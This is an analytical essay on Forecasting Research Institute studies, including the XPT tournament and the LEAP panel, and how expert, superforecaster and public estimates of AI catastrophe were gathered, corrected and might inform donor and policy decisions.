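The superforecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but their low extinction forecasts also rested on other beliefs, such as how hard it would be to kill people in remote places. When they assumed that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, which goes well beyond a gold medal in mathematics, their median forecast for extinction rose only to 1%, still below what AI experts gave without that assumption. The sceptics in the 2023 debate expected powerful AI by 2100 but still thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely.

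I think FRI is right that the scores don't settle the argument about 2100, but "no correlation" understates the AI results. The benchmark results are a decent reason to think the superforecasters' 0.38% was somewhat too low, but a much weaker reason to go all the way to the experts' 3%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the use of track records on long-range questions as an open problem, which seems fair.

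The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One depends on a single person's opinion, since it asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the answer will favour the experts by nine to one, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. Other questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American GDP from software and information services. Others cover global temperature, clean energy, disease outbreaks and nuclear weapons. FRI will then check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk, which would be better evidence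 than the first 38 questions could provide.

### A new panel, and a number that wasn't a probability

In June 2025, FRI began a second source of forecasts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was its first report. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. It also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. But Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

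One of the report's most prominent numbers was wrong. FRI had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that FRI had asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

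That is like the difference between a candidate's share of the vote and the candidate's chance of winning. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 75% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% will if it doesn't. This expert should expect a share of 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10%, or 23%. Another expert gives rapid progress only a 5% chance, but thinks the panel is easily impressed, so that 80% will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will if it doesn't. This expert should also expect a share of 23%, so the two give FRI the same answer even though the first thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the second does.

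FRI asked in this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but FRI can count the panel's votes and reward those who predicted them well. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, although he agreed that FRI should have said "best matching". After more criticism from Bouchard and a blogger called titotal, FRI changed the report. By 2 December 2025 it said that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The change corrected the description of the results, but it couldn't correct the answers of anyone who had misread the question. At least one respondent said he had, and others probably did too.

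Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. In the slow one, AI already handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents had no option for less progress, so the question may have led them to expect more. Murphy replied that the wording "best matching" lets the slow scenario cover anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

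Bouchard cited an earlier FRI survey of the public to show how much wording can matter. People gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when asked for odds and given examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. Murphy thought this showed a problem with measuring very small probabilities, rather than with the framing of questions in general, and said that FRI was testing such effects within LEAP. Both interpretations give reason to be cautious about anyone's estimate of a probability as small as 0.1%.

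### How the panel's expectations changed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave to the same question in the first wave of its survey and in the eighth, nine months later (20 April to 11 May 2026). The question asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's answers hardly changed.

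The individual changes behind these averages were fairly mixed. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one level.

On some questions, the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts. Both groups gave an 80% chance that a majority of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. (This question is also about the panel's opinion, but it asks for the probability of a definite event, which avoids the earlier confusion.) If it happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. FRI also asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, as measured by METR. Superforecasters said 2028 and experts 2030. For the end of 2026, they forecast that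 AI would reach this success rate on tasks of 3.5 and 3.4 hours, respectively. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

This makes it harder to attribute the XPT's deadlock to stubborn superforecasters. They had underestimated AI progress more than the experts had, and they then changed their forecasts more. Superforecasters seem to change their minds about AI when they see what it can do, even if few did so in 2022 when someone argued with them.

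### The 2026 forecasts of catastrophe

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI, with the same death toll as in the XPT's definition, assuming either slow or rapid progress by 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the medians without either assumption.

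| AI catastrophe, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from slow to rapid progress, which matches the forecasts for 2050 and 2100. In the forecasts for 2030, the increase is more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

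The fivefold difference between scenarios may not be due to speed alone. Forecasters may also have had in mind the weaker regulation or fiercer competition that might accompany rapid progress. FRI says that the scenarios only partly isolate the added risk. The 23% and 28% from the first report are predicted votes from a year earlier, so they aren't suitable weights for combining the rows.

FRI also asked about catastrophes from any cause. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share falls to about 30%.

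The Forecasting Research Institute's summary includes only the experts' medians for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. It includes the superforecasters' median for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. We can't assume that superforecasters are now also more worried than experts about the larger catastrophe, because in the 2023 debate the sceptics were more worried than the other side about some lesser harms but far less worried about extinction.

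The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered the benefits of AI and included no new forecasts of catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it's slow. The same rapid scenario raises the forecast risk of catastrophe to 10%.

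In September 2026 FRI added forecasts by AI models, which it updates automatically. The median forecast from four leading models for the probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, considerably higher than the forecasts of LEAP's experts. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. According to FRI, a model matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark in July. As with human forecasters, though, skill on questions with known answers may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

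### Why the new medians can't be compared with the old ones

Comparing the 5% in the middle row of the table with the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave for catastrophe suggests that experts have become less worried. This is a fairer comparison than putting LEAP's 2% and 10% next to the XPT's 0.38% and 3%, which would suggest that everyone has become more worried. Those XPT figures are for extinction, while LEAP's are for the deaths of a tenth of humanity. LEAP's 2% and 10% also assume a particular speed of progress, which the XPT forecasts didn't.

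That conclusion would also be unsafe, because the two figures come from different experts. The XPT's figure comes from 30 people who had volunteered for a months-long tournament about existential risk, and many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism. LEAP's comes from a much larger and broader panel. The mix of professions may not matter much, as FRI found few differences between economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists in the first three waves. Willingness to spend months on existential risk probably matters more. The XPT's participants had also argued in teams before giving their final forecasts, while LEAP's participants answer a survey. To learn whether experts have changed their minds about catastrophe, FRI would have to ask the same people the same question twice, as it did in the eighth wave for AI's effect on society.

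## What FRI tells decision-makers about using the estimates

Karger and Tetlock were wary of very long-range forecasts before the XPT had produced any. In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues wanted tournaments to produce "actionable" forecasts of existential risk, but they saw several obstacles. They thought that feedback is slow, that a bare probability persuades few people because people want to know the reasons for it, and that even a well-explained probability leaves policymakers asking what they should do now.

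They advised policymakers to rely on forecasts up to about ten years ahead, along with the most persuasive arguments for them, and to be wary of much longer ones. Their reasoning was that a forecast's usefulness depends on its accuracy multiplied by the time it gives people to act. A perfect forecast that a solar storm will kill everyone tomorrow is useless. Looking further ahead leaves more time, but costs accuracy, which they assumed falls like this:

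accuracy t years ahead = short-range accuracy × d^√t

If d in the formula is 0.75, the most useful forecasts are for 5 to 10 years ahead. If d is 0.9, which Karger and colleagues hoped reciprocal scoring might achieve, the most useful ones are for 20 to 40 years ahead. The XPT's longest forecasts covered 78 years, from 2022 to 2100. Under the formula, they would keep about 8% of their short-range accuracy if d is 0.75 and 39% if it is 0.9. Both values of d are guesses, so these percentages show only how sceptical Karger and colleagues were. The XPT's best-known numbers, 0.38% and 3%, are long-range forecasts, the kind its designers trusted least.

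In the 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues also insisted that forecasters should report what they believe, and that policymakers should decide afterwards how much caution to add. If policymakers ignore every risk below 1%, they wanted researchers to educate them, not inflate the forecasts. There is a real temptation to inflate forecasts of AI extinction, since the superforecasters' median is below 1% and the experts' is above it. Some people would also reward forecasters for erring on the high side, because they think underestimating an extinction risk is a much worse mistake than overestimating it.

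Tetlock was similarly modest about superforecasting. Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme and unforeseen events, had accused its researchers of pretending that tournaments can measure the risk of ruin. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that this had never been the goal. They had wanted to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions that resolve quickly. Taleb would rather strengthen institutions against shocks that nobody can predict. But Karger and colleagues pointed out that this is expensive, so somebody has to choose which shocks to prepare for. Choosing requires at least a rough estimate of their probabilities.

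### Making assumptions explicit

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger explained what he thinks the XPT's numbers are for. He described forecasting as one approach among several. Congressional hearings on AI already assume that the risk is big enough to matter, but people there rarely say how big they think it is. With a published set of forecasts, they can say whether they are more or less worried than the XPT's participants, and explain why.

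Karger compared this with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has tracked economists' expectations of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. The analogy works well for measuring beliefs but less well for judging their accuracy, because economists can check an inflation forecast within months.

Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, asked which group deserves more weight, and Karger declined to choose. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, he said, but if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it, we may want to defer to experts. Splitting the difference isn't necessarily safe either, because the truth may lie outside the range of both groups. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join a long tournament. On the other side, three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought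 the experts were simply wrong. He also said that his own views on these risks were strongly held and that the report hadn't changed them much. (The Forecasting Research Institute's later accuracy scores didn't settle the question, since short-range accuracy had no clear link to views on risk.)

Karger advised running any calculation with both 0.3% and 3%. If the recommendation stays the same, it doesn't depend on which group we trust, and if it changes, we should be less confident in it. He praised Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* for showing how much its results depend on the choice of forecasts. The test is useful, but Karger also warned that both groups could be wrong in the same direction, so a recommendation that holds at 0.3% and 3% might still fail at 0.003% or 30%. Even a single group's median can change considerably, as when the AI experts'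 median for AI extinction fell from 6% to 3% over the tournament.

How much the gap matters also depends on how the estimates are used. If the probability is eight times higher, so is the expected damage. A government that wants the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 to be below 5% has already met its target if the superforecasters' 2.13% is right, but must cut the risk by more than half if the experts' 12% is right.

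Karger admitted that officials find it hard to act on a "black box number" from people recruited online. American intelligence agencies tried crowd forecasting and found it accurate, but didn't build it into their reports. One reason was that a bad forecast makes an analyst look bad, while people soon forget a good one. Decision-makers also wanted to see the reasoning behind the forecasts, and Karger thought they might be right.

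Even a well-reasoned forecast may not help anyone choose a policy. If the chance of extinction from AI is 3%, we still don't know whether a licensing law would reduce it to 2.9% or to 1%. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with FRI, conceded that it isn't always obvious how policymakers should use the XPT's forecasts. Morris proposed asking how likely an outcome is under each of several policies and using the answers in a cost-benefit calculation. Karger wondered whether people who disagree tenfold about the risk might still agree about policy, for example about making AI companies legally liable for harm. He hadn't tested this, but if they do agree, the disagreement between 0.38% and 3% would matter less.

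### Percentages, odds and very small probabilities

FRI's strongest reason for caution comes from the public survey that Bouchard cited in criticising LEAP. FRI first asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them the question again, this time having them fill in the X in "1 in X".

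| Public's median, by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimates fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. If 8 billion people are alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

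FRI changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the survey how much each contributed. The examples clearly matter, because when FRI removed the lowest of them in a follow-up, several respondents picked the lowest remaining number, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. Those respondents may have been badly calibrated, or they may have wanted to say "extremely unlikely" without having a figure in mind. Either way, it's hard to treat 1 in 30 million as the public's considered view. The 2% is suspect too, because people mostly see percentages in contexts such as elections, where figures below 1% rarely come up.

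An FRI employee, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it had probably affected XPT participants less, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader agreed that the effect was probably smaller for them but pointed out that it could be much smaller and still enormous. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only a thousand, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. In 2024 Karger said that FRI hadn't tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts, but might.

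The XPT's results give some support to the employee. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so a percentage format didn't stop them from giving tiny numbers. This doesn't show that they can judge such small probabilities accurately.

Examples can also raise estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure was about 1 in 50,000. One good guess is weak evidence, but researchers can use questions like this, which have known answers, to find out which ways of asking work best. Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind. Karger said that some methods were producing more accurate forecasts, although the team had data from only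 a few hundred people.

Morris described further plans, including tests in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities. These tests matter for policy because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should treat the smaller number as if it were the larger. A commenter under the post replied that people probably err mostly in one direction, saying 0.001% when they mean something far smaller. Another suspected that forecasters had something milder than extinction in mind. To bring 8 billion people below 5,000, a disaster must kill 99.99994%, while one that kills 99.99% leaves 800,000 alive. Both comments suggest that the XPT's extinction medians are too high, but neither commenter had data on what participants imagined.

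### An example for a donor

FRI does not tell donors which cause to fund. The example below, which is not FRI's, combines the XPT's median forecasts with invented costs to show when the choice between the two groups' forecasts matters.

Suppose a donor wants to prevent human extinction by 2100 and thinks a given sum would reduce the risk from any cause by the same proportion. The superforecasters' median estimates of that risk are 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. The experts' estimate for AI is even higher, at 3%, so the donor can choose to fund work on AI risk without deciding which group to trust.

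If the same sum would remove ten times as large a share of the nuclear risk as of the AI risk, perhaps because few other donors fund nuclear work, the better choice depends on which AI estimate the donor uses. At 0.38%, AI is about 5 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, so reducing nuclear risk is better. At 3%, AI is about 40 times as likely, so reducing AI risk is still better. Both comparisons use the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war, but a donor who trusts specialists about AI should probably trust specialists about nuclear war too. If those specialists were also eight times as worried as the superforecasters, the choice of group would make no difference.

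The ranking is different for a donor who wants to prevent any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The superforecasters considered nuclear war (4%) about twice as likely as AI (2.13%) to cause one. Replacing their AI estimate with the experts' 12% makes AI three times as likely as nuclear war. Even if money is equally effective against both risks, the donor's choice of cause depends on which AI estimate they use. The donor therefore has to decide whether to focus on extinction or on any disaster of this size before deciding which group to trust.

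The gap can also determine whether reducing AI risk is worth funding. For example, a $1 million project might remove a small share of the risk of human extinction from AI, while another charity saves a life for $10,000. The costs below are based only on the 8 billion people alive now.

| Share of the AI risk removed | Cost per life saved, at 0.38% | Cost per life saved, at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | $33,000 | $4,200 |
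| One hundred-thousandth | $3,300 | $420 |

If the project removes a millionth of the risk, it is worth funding on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters'. If it removes ten times as much, it is worth funding on both. On the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million, it would have to remove more than a third of the risk to compete with the other charity. The share of the risk that a project removes is probably harder to estimate than the risk itself, and the XPT didn't measure it. Counting future generations would make the project look much better in every case.

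Another weakness of these calculations is that they use medians. Suppose nine forecasters put a risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%. The median is 0.1%, but a donor who thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right should use the mean, which is about 2.1%. Using the median prevents one eccentric answer from distorting the estimate, but it also discards that answer if it is right.

Individual forecasts in the XPT ranged from zero to at least 22%, a far wider spread than the eightfold gap between the medians suggests. Seven participants, six of them superforecasters, gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero. They probably meant that the risk was too small to bother with. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could ever change the forecaster's mind, and it would earn an infinitely bad score if the event happened under the logarithmic scoring that Karger and colleagues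 recommended for such questions.

### Whether the forecasts change decisions

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold, estimates that effective altruists have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, including tens of millions for FRI. The writer expects visible results for that money, such as the hens no longer living in cages that animal charities can point to, or the roughly 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. But the writer sees little evidence that forecasts have led anyone to a demonstrably better decision, and suspects that funding continues because forecasting is fun and has become part of the movement's culture.

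Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that much of FRI's influence is confidential. He said FRI has informed AI companies' policies on when to build more capable models and has advised senior American national security officials. His clearest public example is a call by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, for grant applications to build better AI benchmarks. XPT forecasters had predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and the tournament had found that progress on them did little to explain disagreements about AI's impact. Rosenberg said these results partly inspired the grants, and that the funder's announcement cites the XPT.

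This is decent evidence that FRI's research has influenced a decision, but not that the extinction estimates have. The funder drew on forecasts for the next few years and on FRI's analysis of disagreement, much as the 2022 paper had recommended. The forecasters underestimated AI progress, but that did no harm here because faster progress only made new benchmarks more urgent.

One of the critics in the discussion objected that it isn't enough to say forecasts informed a policy, because they might have made it worse. Rosenberg agreed that confidentiality makes it hard to show impact publicly, and said that FRI shares its case studies with its funders. The case studies may be enough for the funders, but other donors can't check whether the decisions improved.

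Another critic feared that FRI's advice had weakened AI companies' safety policies, since superforecasters gave AI extinction "only a 1% chance", a figure the critic called ludicrous. The 1% was for extinction from all causes, and Karger made the same mistake in his interview. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work with companies has mostly been about AI's contribution to biological and cyber attacks, where superforecasters and experts tend to agree. If so, the companies have had less need to choose between the two groups' forecasts than a donor worried about extinction has.

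Rosenberg shares some of the critics' disappointment. He wrote that documenting how forecasters underestimated AI progress is less helpful than identifying people whose forecasts deserve trust, which FRI is trying to do through LEAP. He also thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed research that explains the arguments, and that forecasts of a particular policy's effects are often the most useful to decision-makers. The XPT's extinction medians include neither the arguments nor an estimate of any policy's effects.
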